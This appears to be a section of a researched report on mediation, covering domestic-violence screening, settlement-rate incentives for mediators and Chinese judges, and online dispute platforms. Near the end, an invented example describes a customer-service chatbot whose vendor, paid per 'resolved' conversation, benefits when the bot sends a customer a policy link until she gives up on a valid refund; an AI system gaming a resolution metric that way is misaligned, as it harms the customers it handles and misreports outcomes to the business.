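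Mediators try to detect violence by screening for abuse before deciding whether and how to mediate. Rossi, Holtzworth-Munroe and colleagues (2018) note that people agree on the need for systematic screening even though they disagree about whether mediation is safe for these couples. The best-known screening tool, the Mediator's Assessment of Safety Issues and Concerns (MASIC), is an interview that asks about specific behaviour. Someone who would answer no to a general question about domestic violence might say yes when asked whether a partner had ever followed them or taken their wages. The interview measures coercive control separately from other abuse, so it should still identify a controlling husband who rarely hits anyone. *Mediator's Assessment of Safety Issues and Concerns (MASIC)* (Pokman, Rossi and colleagues, 2014) reports tests of the interview's reliability and validity on 391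 clients of family mediation clinics.

The mediator then has to decide what to do with the answers. Indiana University's *Mediator Case Evaluation* tells mediators not to force a victim to take part. Even if a victim wants to mediate, the mediator should consider the risks, possible coercion and what precautions to take, because some victims don't believe they are in danger.

Few mediators seem to do all this. *New, Free IPV Screening Tool Can Help Ensure that Mediation is Safe* (Feinstein, 2023) cites a survey in which only 11% of family mediators had screened for violence, or seen the results of someone else's screening, before the mediation. Feinstein hopes a shorter version of the MASIC will help. Its developers chose the questions using item response theory, a statistical method for estimating how much each question adds to a measurement (Applegate, 2024, *Comprehensive Guidance for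 Using the MASIC-S*).

### What mediators in San Diego left out

Mediation is usually confidential, which makes it hard to check what mediators do when somebody reports violence. Saccuzzo, Johnson and Koen (2003), in *Mandatory Custody Mediation*, were able to check because of a local rule in San Diego. If parents there failed to agree on custody, the mediator wrote a report to the judge with a recommendation, and the report went into the public court file. The researchers compared 200 cases that showed signs of domestic violence with 200 that did not, all filed in 1996. Three trained raters coded each report without seeing the court's screening form.

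In 123 cases, the current screening form contained an explicit allegation of violence. Mediators did not address it in 70 of their reports (57%). In the 70 cases where the form also listed a temporary restraining order, they still left the allegation out of 36 reports. Some wrote vaguely of "quarreling" or an "incident", and others concentrated on drugs or child abuse.

A mediator who left violence out of her report may have noticed the allegation and disbelieved it, but the judge still would not have heard about it from her. Judges relied on these reports. An earlier study of custody decisions in San Diego, which Saccuzzo and colleagues cite, found that the mediator's recommendation directly predicted the judge's decision in 60% of cases.

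Mediators also identified violence in 37 of the 252 cases where the person filling in the form had denied both violence and a restraining order. In most of those 37, that person was the alleged abuser or a lawyer.

One father had written that there was no history of violence. The mother brought a domestic violence support worker to the first mediation, and the parents agreed that his visits would be supervised. She came to the second mediation without the support worker, and nobody discussed violence. The father did not need to shout or threaten to leave. The mediator found him "insightful and understanding" and gave him unsupervised contact. When he brought the children back from the first visit, he assaulted the mother in front of them.

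Rivera and colleagues quote a much lower rate of missed violence, 15%, from Johnson, Saccuzzo and Koen's 2005 article. The two figures may not measure the same thing. The nearest number in the 2003 report, 14.7%, is the share of forms denying violence in which the mediator found it anyway, so it would reflect a failure of the forms.

The NIJ Journal, published by the research arm of the US Justice Department, reports that lawyers often advised abused mothers not to tell the mediator about the abuse, and that women who did tell often got worse results. Rivera and colleagues summarise the 2005 findings on which this is based. Mediators were more likely to recommend sole custody for a violent father when they had been told about the violence. When a father had threatened the mother, mediators recommended protected handovers of the children in 75% of the cases classed as non-violent but only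 32% of those classed as violent. The cases in which mothers disclosed violence may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that disclosure hurt them. But screening interviews won't work if lawyers have good reason to advise their clients not to mention abuse.

The San Diego study cannot show whether frightened parents concede more, because the researchers left out every case that settled, which would have excluded Ruth, who signed after ten minutes. Saccuzzo and colleagues describe a study by Mathis and Tanner (1998) of 131 divorcing couples under court order. About 73% reached a full or partial agreement, and 60% of the couples who agreed reported some violence. Even the most violent couples agreed to joint custody with standard visits for the father. Mathis and Tanner suggested that abused spouses may have given up safety to end the conflict, but had no data to test this. The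 mothers may also have agreed because they expected a judge to order much the same.

Mediators who identify violence may still do little about it. *Mediator Assessment, documentation, and disposition of child custody cases*, by Beck and colleagues, examined a county whose training and screening Rivera and colleagues call exemplary. By their account, mediators there identified violence in 59% of 1,015 cases that involved it. They screened 7% out of mediation and made special arrangements in 19%, most often measures such as security escorts, separate waiting rooms or staggered departures. Fewer than 1% of the cases with special arrangements had sessions or screening on separate days. Separate waiting rooms may prevent an assault outside the session, but they don't help a wife who is afraid to contradict her husband during it.

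### Nineteen mothers in Michigan

Rivera and colleagues interviewed 19 women who had divorced abusive husbands. *Safety Concerns and Conciliation Experiences Among Women Divorcing Controlling or Abusive Husbands* (Rivera, 2010) gives a fuller account of the same interviews. The women had met with court officials called conciliators, who recommended a custody arrangement whether or not the parents agreed. Like the San Diego mediators, they therefore had more power than an ordinary mediator.

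Sixteen of the women told the conciliator about the abuse. Many felt this made little difference, especially if the husband had been controlling rather than physically violent. Toni said that when she described her husband's control, the conciliator asked for documentation. She had none, because people don't normally call the police about somebody who hasn't hit them. Six women had restraining orders, but only one got a separate meeting. Another woman said the room was so small that her husband was able to kick her, and she stopped talking.

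Some women were afraid of the conciliator as well as the husband. Ashley wanted a safer custody arrangement but did not object to the one she got, because she worried that the conciliator would give the father full custody if she did. This fear depended on the conciliator's power to make recommendations.

Nine of the fathers behaved belligerently in the meeting, and Rivera concludes that in nearly every case this helped the mother get the custody she had asked for. If so, this is evidence against the idea that mediators give way to the more belligerent parent. But the thesis's table of cases gives Rivera's conclusion little support. Among the cases where the father wanted custody and could have been given it, mothers got what they had asked for in three of the six with a belligerent father and two of the five with a calmer one. The claim that belligerence helped the mothers comes mostly from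 what the women said about their meetings.

A mediator's goal plausibly affects how they respond to a father's anger. If a father can't control his temper for an hour, a conciliator who has to decide which parent should look after the children learns something relevant to that decision. A mediator who only wants both parents to sign doesn't need that information, and may try to placate him.

The sample is also small and unusual. The researchers picked cases in which someone had objected to the custody arrangement, and more than half of the 174 women they tried to reach had disconnected phone numbers. They heard only the mothers' side, but they asked each woman what she had wanted and compared it with what the conciliator recommended. Ten got the arrangement they wanted and eight got less.

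### The trial in Washington, D.C.

*Intimate Partner Violence (IPV) and Family Dispute Resolution* (Holtzworth-Munroe, Beck and colleagues, 2021) describes a randomised trial that tested whether mediation could be made safe for parents who reported high levels of violence. The parents had come to a court mediation programme in Washington. The researchers assigned 64 cases to shuttle mediation, which keeps the parents in separate rooms, and 65 to mediation by video, and sent 67 back to court.

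*For Family Cases Involving Reports of Intimate Partner Violence* (Shack, 2021) reports that parents felt safer in mediation than in court and were more satisfied with the process. The court cases took three times as long to resolve. Parents preferred shuttle mediation to video mediation, and the mediators considered both safe.

The advantage in safety did not last. *Enhancing Safety for Separating Families Affected by Domestic and Family Violence*, a review of the research, reports no difference in safety after a year between parents who had mediated and those who had gone to court. This is reassuring about mediation, but the trial had about 65 cases in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference in the rate of an event as uncommon as serious assault.

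Gifford, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Intimate Partner Violence Predicting Outcomes in Specialized Mediation and Traditional Litigation*, examined whether more severe violence predicted worse outcomes. In all three groups, parents who had reported more violence at the start reported more abuse and harassment a year later. In the video group, they also felt less safe and took longer to finish, which fits the parents' preference for shuttle mediation. Most of these effects were small.

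Two features of the trial limit what courts can conclude from it. The researchers gave the mediators special training, which they describe in *Preparing Mediators to Mediate*, so the results may not hold for the many mediators who do not even screen for violence. No group had ordinary mediation with both parents in one room, so the trial compares mediation at a distance with court and does not show how much of the benefit came from keeping the parents apart.

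The main results also don't show who made the concessions. Ruth might be very satisfied with a process that ended her dealings with Karl in an afternoon, even if she gave up a lot. Speed is ambiguous too, because frightened people may settle quickly. The same review reports that parents who reached an agreement in mediation felt safer than those who did not, but some may have felt safer because they had given a violent partner what he wanted.

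To find out who conceded, researchers would have to ask each parent privately, before the first session, what they wanted and how afraid they were. They could then compare those answers with the final terms, and compare what frightened parents conceded in mediation with what similar parents lost in court. Rivera and colleagues made only the first comparison, with 19 mothers, but a trial of this size could make both.

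### Whether courts should offer mediation at all

Some critics would ban mediation wherever there has been violence. The lawyer Joan Zorza, quoted by Saccuzzo and colleagues, argued that even the most skilled mediator cannot make up for a victim's fear and powerlessness. The case for a ban rests partly on evidence that mediators miss violence. If they cannot reliably tell Ruth from a wife who has decided that the house isn't worth a fight, a rule that lets them judge when to mediate will fail the people it is meant to protect.

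A narrower position is that nobody should have to mediate with a violent partner. The Istanbul Convention, a 2011 Council of Europe treaty on violence against women and domestic violence, requires its member states to prohibit compulsory mediation, but not voluntary mediation, in the cases of violence it covers. Australia requires separated parents to attempt dispute resolution before going to court (Cleak, Schofield and Bickerdike, *Efficacy of family mediation and the role of family violence*, 2014), although its law makes exceptions for violence. Rules in American states have ranged from an opt-out for victims to a bare requirement that someone assess the case. *Addressing Domestic Violence in Mediation* (2021) argues that states should at least all screen in the same way, and choose exemptions that suit each programme's size and budget.

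Whether mediation is opt-out or opt-in matters to someone who is afraid. To opt out, Ruth has to tell the court about the violence, and Karl may hear of it. If mediation happens only when both of them ask for it, she can avoid it by doing nothing. But Karl can order her to ask. So even under an opt-in rule, somebody has to interview her alone and find out whether asking was her own idea.

Supporters of mediation answer that the alternative is court, where victims face other pressures. *A systematic review of qualitative studies* describes mothers who had to share waiting rooms with their abusers and face hostile questioning from court officials. Some said their own lawyers had coached them to play down the violence. In *The psychological impact on mothers who have experienced domestic violence*, another review, fifteen articles reported that the family court system had victimised mothers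 again, for example by dismissing what they said. In the Washington trial, the parents in the court group who had suffered the most violence felt less safe and were more likely to return to court within a year. A ban on mediation would send all victims to court, including those who would rather not go.

But unlike a mediator, a judge can order what Karl refuses to accept. Gifford and colleagues found that in the court group, mothers who reported more violence were more likely to get sole legal custody. In mediation, a father would have to agree to that. A less welcome result in the same group was that when fathers reported suffering more violence, joint custody was more likely and mothers got fewer hours with their children.

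The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Indiana University's guidance, which comes from the school where several of the trial's researchers work, rejects forced mediation as firmly as the Istanbul Convention does. They still disagree about whether a victim who says she wants to mediate should be able to, and how far to trust the people who do the screening. On the present evidence, it seems reasonable to offer her shuttle mediation after proper screening, but not ordinary mediation without screening.

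In shuttle mediation, Ruth no longer has to look at Karl, but a mediator who tells her that Karl is getting angry may be passing on a threat. NJEP lists checking for lopsided agreements among the special procedures that mediators use in these cases. Here that would mean asking Ruth privately why she is taking $26,000 when she expected a court to award her $40,000. Asking takes time, and the mediator could lose the settlement if she answers honestly.

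## Settlement rates: what happens when mediators are judged by agreements

Ruth's honest answer would do her mediator little harm if nobody counted settlements. But court officials who defend a mediation programme's budget can cite the share of cases it settles. Those who keep the roster, the court's list of approved mediators, can use the same figure to decide whom to keep and who gets the next case. Some private mediators advertise their rates, and some online platforms set targets. In China, courts have ranked judges by how many of their cases ended in mediation. American mediators' code of conduct lists higher settlement rates as a reason a mediator might undermine self-determination.

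How much a mediator's settlement rate matters to her depends on how she gets her work. *Bringing Transparency and Accountability (with a Dash of Competition)* (Welsh, 2020) reports that 42 federal district courts had panels of private mediators in 2011, and that most courts with such rosters make the parties pay. A mediator on one of these panels needs people to choose her again, but they may not choose her for her settlement rate. *Making Deals in Court-Connected Mediation* (Welsh, 2001) observed that people selected mediators for civil cases by their ability to value a claim and assess each side's strengths and weaknesses.

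### Two mediators and four claims

In an invented example, two mediators each handle the same four claims for $10,000. The second column shows what a court would order, excluding legal costs.

| Claim | Court would order | First mediator | Second mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid invoice, no defence | $10,000 | Settles at $9,500 | Settles at $6,000 |
| Repair job, both sides at fault | $5,000 | Settles at $5,000 | Settles at $4,000 |
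| Claim against the wrong person | $0 | No deal | Settles at $2,000 |
| Deposit, from a landlord who keeps every tenant's | $10,000 | No deal | Settles at $5,000 |

The first mediator has a settlement rate of 50% and the second has a rate of 100%. But the second reached that rate by having a creditor give up $4,000 of an undisputed debt and a stranger who owed nothing pay $2,000. The tenant recovered half the deposit, and no judge told the landlord to stop. The two cases the first mediator failed to settle were the claims a judge most needed to decide. Legal costs would soften the contrast, since someone sued by mistake might sensibly pay $500 to avoid a day in court. But an official who saw only the two rates would send the next case to the second mediator.

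The official would also not know how many of these cases would have settled anyway. Welsh (2021), in *But Is It Good*, cites an estimate that about 68% of the federal civil cases that ended in 2005 settled. A mediator who settles 60% of her cases may mostly be settling cases the lawyers would have settled themselves a few months later.

Some people benefit from mediation without settling. The Scottish Government's *Mediation in civil justice*, a review of international evidence, describes a study that compared the ordinary court process with alternatives such as mediation. People who had tried an alternative were more likely to report that they could express their concerns and that all the underlying issues had come out. This was true even of those who had not reached an agreement.

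In other cases, one side never intends to settle. In *Using Dispute System Design Methods to Promote Good-Faith Participation*, Lande quotes a Toronto litigator who considered compulsory mediation "custom made" for a client who wanted to drag out a dispute. Lande told the ABA Journal that if a party isn't participating meaningfully, it is better to end the mediation than to coerce a settlement. A mediator who follows this advice lowers her settlement rate.

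### Easy cases, luck and skill in British Columbia

Vander Veen and Mallard (2012), in *Three Years of Court-Connected Small Claims Mediations*, analysed 4,327 cases from a court programme in British Columbia. Each case got one free two-hour session. The programme assigned mediators solely by availability and location, so they could not pick easy cases or get more work from the programme by having a high settlement rate. The programme counted a case as settled only if the parties completed a particular form by the end of the session.

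On that definition, 49% of the cases settled. Victoria's rate was 64% and Vancouver's was 43%. Vancouver handled claims of up to $25,000, while the other courts stopped at $10,000. Larger claims settled less often, so Vancouver's mediators were not necessarily worse. The rate was between 55% and 65% for claims below $5,000 and 33% for claims of exactly $25,000. Many of those $25,000 claimants had probably given up part of a bigger claim to use the small claims court.

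A programme can therefore raise its settlement rate by turning cases away. Vander Veen and Mallard calculate that without the $25,000 claims, the rate would have been 52% instead of 49%, but their figures imply that about 260 fewer disputes would have settled in mediation. They mention limiting claim size as an option, but also recommend research into how to settle the larger claims.

Among mediators who had handled at least 45 cases, settlement rates ran from 28% to 73%. The mediator's identity predicted settlement better than the size or type of the claim did, but it explained only about 7% of the variation. Luck accounts for some of the spread, since a mediator with a true rate of 49% could easily record anything from 34% to 64% over 45 cases. But the differences overall were too large to be chance alone, so some mediators were probably better than others at getting agreements.

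The researchers did not record how those mediators achieved their settlement rates. The one with the 73% rate may have been good at finding terms that suited both sides, or at wearing down whoever gave way. The programme required mediators to focus on the parties' interests and not to give legal opinions, which would have limited how far they evaluated each side's case. A mediator could still have pressed the contractor by asking three times in two hours how much the contractor needed the money.

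Edwards (2013) found that lawyers' settlement rates in other cases affected whether a particular case settled, and that complex cases were more likely to end in impasse. A mediator judged by her settlement rate can therefore lose her place on a roster because of the lawyers she happened to get.

Changing who has to attend will also change the settlement rate. Since May 2024, courts in England and Wales have sent most defended money claims of up to £10,000 to a free one-hour mediation by telephone. The parties have to take part but don't have to settle. Before that, the service mediated only when both sides agreed. A fall in its settlement rate would not show that the mediators had got worse, because they now see people who would once have declined. A rise might mean that reluctant people found a deal once they started talking, or that they thought they had to accept one. To judge the scheme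 fairly, officials would need to know the terms of the settlements as well as the rate.

### What American courts measure

Most American courts do not publicly judge mediators by agreements, though they may do so privately. Welsh examined what every state court system published about its civil cases and found that Georgia and Idaho gave no figures. Thirteen states reported settlements or voluntary dismissals in some form, but not always usefully. Michigan, for example, grouped settlements with uncontested cases and defaults.

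Only Florida and Illinois regularly reported how many cases ended through mediation or arbitration in a form comparable with the overall figures, and Illinois did so only for arbitration. Welsh infers that many states see their courts' main job as receiving and disposing of cases.

Mediators can hardly compete on rates that nobody publishes, which slightly weakens the first premise of the argument about them. But courts may track the rates privately, and an official who knows only a mediator's rate will probably rely on it. Wall and colleagues thought the civil mediators they studied were judged by their agreement rates, whatever the courts published.

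Judges who refer cases to mediation may have little more than an impression of how well it works. For *All Rise, the Court Is in Session*, McAdoo surveyed trial judges in Minnesota, who believed that mediation led to better and more durable settlements. McAdoo questions this belief because so little is known about settlements, mediated or not.

Welsh's remedy starts with "bare bones" data. Courts would report how many cases were eligible for each process, how many they referred, how many went through it and how many settled. They would also report how fair the parties thought the process and the outcome were. The federal courts for the Northern and Central Districts of California already did this when Welsh wrote.

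She would then add three things that bear more directly on harm:

- the terms of each settlement, including the dollar amount
- the demographics of the parties and the mediators
- the number of cases that return to court because somebody did not comply

Welsh would also require this of private mediators if the parties want to be able to ask a court to enforce their agreements. Courts would occasionally record what mediators do in sessions, such as how much they use caucuses and when they start testing each side's case.

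With such data, a court could check whether women settle for less than men in similar cases, or whether one mediator's agreements often break down. It would be harder to tell whether mediators press the party more willing to move. Welsh's list omits opening demands and offers, so a contractor who came down from $30,000 to $22,000 would look the same as one who had asked for $22,000 and got it. Even with the opening figures, a court could not tell whether the first contractor had simply overcharged.

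Resolution Systems Institute's *National Standards for Court-Connected Mediation Programs* (1999) cover inappropriate pressure to settle, along with mediators' pay and their communications with the court. They guide courts that set up or run programmes, so the people who design a programme share responsibility for the pressure in it. The institute still recommends them as a planning checklist. A court could follow every item and still encourage such pressure by telling its mediators that it expects 70% of cases to settle.

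### Chinese judges and divorce

Chinese courts provide the clearest example of explicit targets. Judges there mediate their own cases and can rule if the parties don't agree, so they have far more power than an ordinary mediator. From the late 2000s, court leaders promoted mediation over judgment, and many courts set target percentages and ranked judges by them. In December 2014, the Supreme People's Court announced that it would stop ranking the country's high courts on performance indicators.

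Courts still measured judges in other ways. Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site, reports that courts assess judges partly on how many cases they resolve and how many of their rulings the parties appeal. The government also wants judges to avoid social conflict. As a result, judges generally dismiss a divorce petition the first time it is filed. Women file about 70% of these petitions. If the petitioner files again, judges often push the couple into mediation, which saves them from writing a complicated ruling on property and from an appeal or retaliation by the husband.

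If Ruth were divorcing Karl in such a court, a judge might already have dismissed her first petition. She could then leave the marriage only if Karl agreed or the judge made a ruling he would rather avoid. Karl could wait or appeal. The judge's safest way to close the file would be to persuade Ruth to let Karl keep more of the house. The early dismissal would already have weakened whichever spouse wanted to leave, so the judge could do this without favouring husbands.

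For *The Judge as a Negotiator* (2021), Xin He, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, mainly observed one civil judge in a basic-level court in inland China. The behaviour he describes closely matches both halves of the suspicion about mediators. The judge persuaded or cajoled people into settling if they were poor, new to the courtroom, confused about the law or too timid to stand up to her. But she often helped along the claims of people who could mount credible political resistance.

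It is unclear how far pliability explains this. The people who gave way to the judge were often vulnerable in ways that would have weakened them in front of anyone. She accommodated others because they could cause her political trouble, so a litigant who merely shouted might not have got the same treatment.

In *Pragmatic Discourse and Gender Inequality in China*, He and Ng analysed courtroom dialogue from divorce trials. They concluded that judges sincerely tried to protect women's rights but often reinforced male dominance without meaning to.

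Ethan Michelson is more critical in *Decoupling* (2022). He found that judges took men's claims more seriously than women's and gave women more of their patronising advice about saving the marriage. Allegations of domestic violence did not make judges more likely to grant a divorce. These findings concern judges' decisions rather than mediation, but they show what a wife could expect if she refused to settle. With such a poor alternative, she might concede a great deal even to a judge who put no pressure on her.

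More rulings and less mediation would not necessarily help her. In *Mediatory Versus Legalistic Discourse in Chinese Courts*, He, Li and Feng compared two styles of handling divorce cases and found that the mediatory style seemed to resolve disputes better. One major reason was that the legalistic style tended to suppress what really mattered.

### Whether the targets cause the behaviour

In *Why Don't Chinese Divorce Courts Better Protect Women?*, He largely blames the incentives that lead judges to put efficiency and stability first, and argues that reform has to change them. But HKU Bulletin's *Men Win out in Divorce in China* (2022), an article about his research, also mentions traditional values about gender and unequal incomes. Even without targets, a judge might still think that a wife should be patient, and a wife who earns less than her husband might still give up the flat because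 she can't afford to keep it. *Beyond law and politics*, an empirical study of judicial mediation in China, likewise finds many influences on judges' behaviour.

Wei and Xin (2013), in *Does gender play a role in divorce mediation?*, found that male and female judges in China used the same strategies to settle divorces. This suggests that the job shapes their behaviour more than their gender does. However, the strategies were similar to those Silbey and Merry saw in American programmes in the 1980s, where mediators faced no rankings comparable to the Chinese ones. The rankings may have made judges use these strategies more often, but mediators evidently use them without rankings too.

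Researchers cannot easily test the effect of the national ranking by comparing judges' behaviour before and after the Supreme People's Court's announcement in 2014. In 2015 Chinese courts began to accept new cases much more readily, which added to judges' workloads, so a judge who pressed people to settle in 2016 may have been responding to her caseload. Local courts could also keep their own targets after the national ranking ended.

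The few randomised studies of mediation usually test whether it changes what happens to a case. The Resolution Systems Institute summarises a study of 1,811 cases in court pilot programmes, some of which had been randomly assigned to mediation or not. Such a study can't show whether mediators behave differently when their income or reputation depends on a settlement, because it doesn't vary what they stand to gain.

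Conlon and colleagues varied the mediators' incentive to get agreements in their lottery-ticket experiment, but they reported no corresponding effect on pressing, and their two programmed managers were equally pliable. None of the studies of working mediators and judges changed the incentive while holding everything else constant.

A programme like the one in British Columbia could run that experiment, because it already assigned mediators without regard to their record. It could choose half of them at random and tell them that their settlement rates would determine how much work they got. Researchers would record each side's early offers and the final terms, and ask both sides how hard the mediator had pressed them. If the suspicion is right, those mediators would put most of the extra pressure on whichever side had moved more readily at the start. That side would also get worse terms, even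 if no more cases settled.

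## Resolution targets on online dispute platforms

A court or company that handles disputes online can seek more settlements by changing a deadline or a form, which affects every case at once, whereas an official with a roster of mediators has to influence each of them. Online dispute resolution means negotiating, mediating or deciding disputes through a website or app. According to *(A)I rest my case* (Duncan, Leroni and Mahomed, 2026), it dates from the late 1990s and at first dealt mainly with online purchases. Michigan Courts define it broadly enough to include help from a "neutral human or machine third party".

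### From a form to a decision

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *2024/2025 Annual Report* (2025) describes how a case moves through Canada's first online tribunal, which handles small claims of up to $5,000 and other disputes in British Columbia. A person with a complaint first fills out a diagnostic form called the Solution Explorer, which provides free legal information and template letters and directs them to the right claim form. After the other side responds, the two can negotiate on a private platform. If that fails, a case manager tries to help them agree, much as a mediator would. A tribunal member decides any remaining cases, and courts can enforce the decisions.

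Some platforms automate the negotiation itself. As Duncan and colleagues explain, each side enters a confidential figure and an algorithm checks for an overlap. If the contractor enters $21,000 and the homeowner enters $27,000, a program that splits the difference will set the price at $24,000. If the homeowner is firmer and enters $22,000, the price will be $21,500. The firmer side therefore does better even though the program doesn't press either party.

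An operator with a target for agreements could go further. It could pre-fill the contractor's offer box with $22,500, because earlier claimants had usually accepted three quarters of what they asked for. It could also have the program send reminders where they had most often led to a settlement, and most would soon go to people like the contractor. Both examples are hypothetical, but operators do set deadlines and fees that affect how long people can hold out.

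Shestowsky and Shack evaluated a Texas court in *Online Dispute Resolution for Debt and Small Claims Cases* (2022). The court gave people 45 days to negotiate by message. Either side could ask for a mediator during that time, and the mediation had to finish within 30 days. In Utah, the court's facilitator starts preparing a small claims case for trial if the parties have not settled within two weeks.

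The tribunal in British Columbia charges for most decisions. It usually refunds its fees if the parties agree before the decision stage, except in vehicle accident claims. Its cases took an average of 277 days in 2024–25, up from 208 the year before. The tribunal attributes the increase to rising demand and too few staff. One participant praised the process for putting "positive pressure on both parties" to settle, but the pressure is probably greater on a party who needs the money soon.

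### What counts as resolved

Operators also choose what to count. The Michigan Community Dispute Resolution Program is a network of mediation centres that work both online and in person. *Evaluation of Two Statewide Virtual Dispute Resolution Services in Michigan* (Pizzuti and Campbell, 2022) is an outside study of the same network that used a different measure. The table's figure for online shops comes from *NCSC’s evaluation shows potential for Utah’s ODR project* (National Center for State Courts, 2020), and its figure for the EU's own platform comes from *Regulation (EU) 2024/3228* (European Union, 2024).

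| Source | What the figure counts | Figure | What happens to abandoned cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Resolution Tribunal, 2024–25 | Closed disputes that ended by agreement or withdrawal | 54% | Claims that people withdraw count as resolved; defaults are separate |
| Michigan Community Dispute Resolution Program, 2024 | Cases settled, where all parties agreed to take part | 63% | Left out if someone never agreed to take part |
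| Pizzuti and Campbell, 2021 | Referred cases that ended in agreement, with or without mediation | 59% | Count as unresolved |
| National Center for State Courts | Online shops' disputes that ended without a mediator or judge | 90% | Unclear |
| European Union | Complaints that the trader agreed to take to an outside body | 2% | Count as failures if the trader ignores them |

The tribunal's 54% is hard to interpret because people withdraw claims for different reasons. The tribunal says many do so after reaching a deal, but others may have got tired of waiting. A monthly report from the Civil Resolution Tribunal in 2026 separates withdrawals from agreements. Of the 548 small claims closed that month, claimants withdrew 232 and the tribunal recorded only 22 as resolved by agreement. Another 190 ended because somebody failed to respond or broke the tribunal's rules, and members decided the remaining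 104. Between 4% and 46% of the cases may therefore have ended in a deal, depending on how many of the withdrawals followed one.

The tribunal is more generous in interpreting usage figures for its diagnostic form, the Solution Explorer. People used the form 35,146 times in 2024–25, and only a quarter of those uses led to a claim. The tribunal takes this to suggest that many people resolved their disputes on their own. Some probably did, but the form is anonymous, so the tribunal cannot tell them apart from people who gave up.

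In the Texas programme, both sides used the platform in 81 cases, and about 59 of these (73%) ended before trial. Those 59 were 17% of the 341 cases in which the court offered the platform, and less than 3% of the 2,148 debt and small claims cases filed during the pilot. In most of the filed cases, the defendant never filed an answer. Cases that did not use the platform ended before trial about as often, so the 73% is not evidence that the platform produced settlements. Shestowsky and Shack could not find out how many people reached agreement on the platform.

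Michigan also runs a statewide negotiation website called MI-Resolve. Its vendor could not give Pizzuti and Campbell any data on how many people used it or what happened to their cases. The 59% in the table is for sessions the centres held mostly over Zoom. The figure was 71% before the pandemic, and it fell in large part because the centres could not reach people or people did not turn up. Among cases that reached mediation, 68% ended in agreement.

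The EU's platform let consumers ask traders to use an approved dispute body, but did not resolve disputes itself. Traders could avoid the process by ignoring the request, without getting angry or threatening to leave. Two to three million people visited the platform each year, yet only about 200 cases a year reached a dispute body. The platform stopped taking complaints in March 2025 and closed that July.

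### Silent debtors in Utah

In Utah small claims, not replying has the opposite effect. Under the rules in Utah Courts' *Online Dispute Resolution* (2019), if the plaintiff doesn't register on the platform, the case is dismissed without prejudice and can be refiled. If the defendant neither registers nor asks for an exemption, the plaintiff can request a default judgment for the full amount. The Utah Supreme Court, which set up the pilot in *Standing Order No. 13* (2018), expected it to get more people to take part.

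The Markup's *Payday Lenders Are Big Winners in Utah’s Chatroom Justice Program* (2022) describes Samantha Thompson, who fell behind on a payday loan. The lender sued her, and she overlooked a notice on the third page of a five-page summons telling her to register within 14 days. She ended up owing $671.42 for the loan and interest, plus $324 in court fees, and the court let the lender take the money from her wages.

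In West Valley City, the court with the longest record, the share of cases ending in default rose from about 43% to 59% after the platform was introduced. Five payday lenders filed 83% of the cases there. The default rate stayed at about one in five when individuals sued, but rose from 46% to 62% when businesses did. Debtors might have missed the deadline because the summons was confusing. In usability tests (Butler, Mauet and colleagues, 2020, *The Utah Online Dispute Resolution Platform*), people had serious trouble at several points from the summons to the settlement.

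But a confusing summons should also have raised the rate in cases brought by individuals. One possible reason it did not is that a repeat filer knows exactly when to ask for a default. The Markup reviewed dozens of cases in which payday lenders asked for one immediately after the deadline.

Other figures show defaults falling. In Orem, the only other court with enough data, they fell from 51% to 46%. Law360's *Can Online 'Pajama Courts' Reshape Justice?* reports preliminary figures from Constandinos Himonas, the Utah justice who led the project. By his account, defaults fell from 71% to 54% and the share of defendants taking part rose from 14% to 25%. His starting figure is so much higher than The Markup's that the two were probably counting different cases. The Markup's comparison is also limited, because it is a simple before-and-after one and the later period includes most of the first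 year of the pandemic.

The National Center for State Courts found that most cases in the Utah pilot finished five weeks sooner on average. But a default also closes a case quickly, so a court that aimed for speed could meet its target while more debtors lost without saying anything.

None of this shows that the platform presses people who give in easily. Thompson would have liked to negotiate a payment plan but never got the chance, and the facilitator joins a case only once both sides have signed in. It is less clear how much debtors concede when they do sign in. The owner of the company that sued Thompson says she has accepted less than the original debt and payments as low as $10 a month. Himonas told Law360 that the average settlement was 5% higher than the underlying claim. Interest or court fees might explain the difference, but if he is right, many debtors got extra time to pay rather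 than a smaller debt.

Utah eventually simplified the summons in February 2022, adding a shorter web address and a code people could scan with a phone, but the summons still did not mention the online system until the third page. The rule about silence still applies in at least one place. Utah Courts' *Ad Hoc Committee on High Volume Case Filings Agenda* (2026) states that when Cache County has no justice court judge, a small claims defendant there who neither registers nor opts out is in default.

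### Online shops and payment per resolution

eBay's system handled about 60 million disputes a year at its peak, according to Duncan and colleagues. The National Center for State Courts gives a similar number for online retailers as a whole, along with the 90% that end without a mediator or judge. Ending without a mediator is not the same as reaching an agreement. On PayPal, for example, the buyer and seller first exchange messages, and PayPal decides the case only if one of them escalates it. If neither does, the dispute eventually closes. A buyer who has lost interest in a $12 phone case and a buyer who has received a full refund could both add to a company's resolution rate.

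Sellers may give way for a different reason, to avoid losing sales over a bad rating. Suppose a buyer claims that a $15 lamp arrived broken, and the seller has good reason to doubt it. If a bad rating would cost more than $15 in lost sales, the seller is better off refunding the money anyway. The seller is then the party more likely to move, and the buyer gains by threatening a bad rating. Friedman and colleagues' eBay data don't include settlement terms, so they can't show how often this happens.

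Some companies that sell automated customer service charge for each conversation their software resolves, which gives them a financial reason to count conversations as resolved. In an invented example, a shop pays its vendor $1 for each conversation in which the customer neither writes back within two days nor asks for a human. A customer wants $40 back for a late delivery. The chatbot sends her a link to the refund policy, she gives up, and the vendor earns $1. If the chatbot had passed her to an employee who gave her the $40, the vendor would have earned nothing.

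The shop could instead pay the vendor only when the customer confirms that the problem is solved. That would remove the reward for wearing customers down, but it would give the vendor a reason to be generous with the shop's money, because a refund is the quickest way to get a customer to say yes. The shop can limit this by checking the transcripts and changing vendors. Customers are in a weaker position, since they did not choose the vendor and probably don't know how it gets paid.

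A customer service chatbot works for one side, so its incentives differ from a mediator's. Michigan's mediation centres have a milder incentive that is closer to a mediator's. Their annual grants depend partly on a performance score, and if settlements count towards that score, a centre loses money when its mediators let talks fail.

### AI tools in service by 2026

The American Arbitration Association is the largest private dispute provider in the United States. The AI tools it had launched by mid-2026 draft documents or predict decisions. Unlike researchers' experimental AI mediators, they do not try to talk two parties into a deal. National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) describes the best-known tool, launched in late 2025 for construction disputes. If the parties opt in, the software summarises their submissions, they correct the summary, and it drafts an award that a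 human arbitrator can revise before making it final. As of May 2026 it was available only for two-party cases decided on documents, with claims of up to $25,000.

The AI Arbitrator has no obvious reason to press the contractor for a concession, because it drafts an award whether or not the contractor concedes. The greater risk is that the human arbitrator relies too much on that draft.

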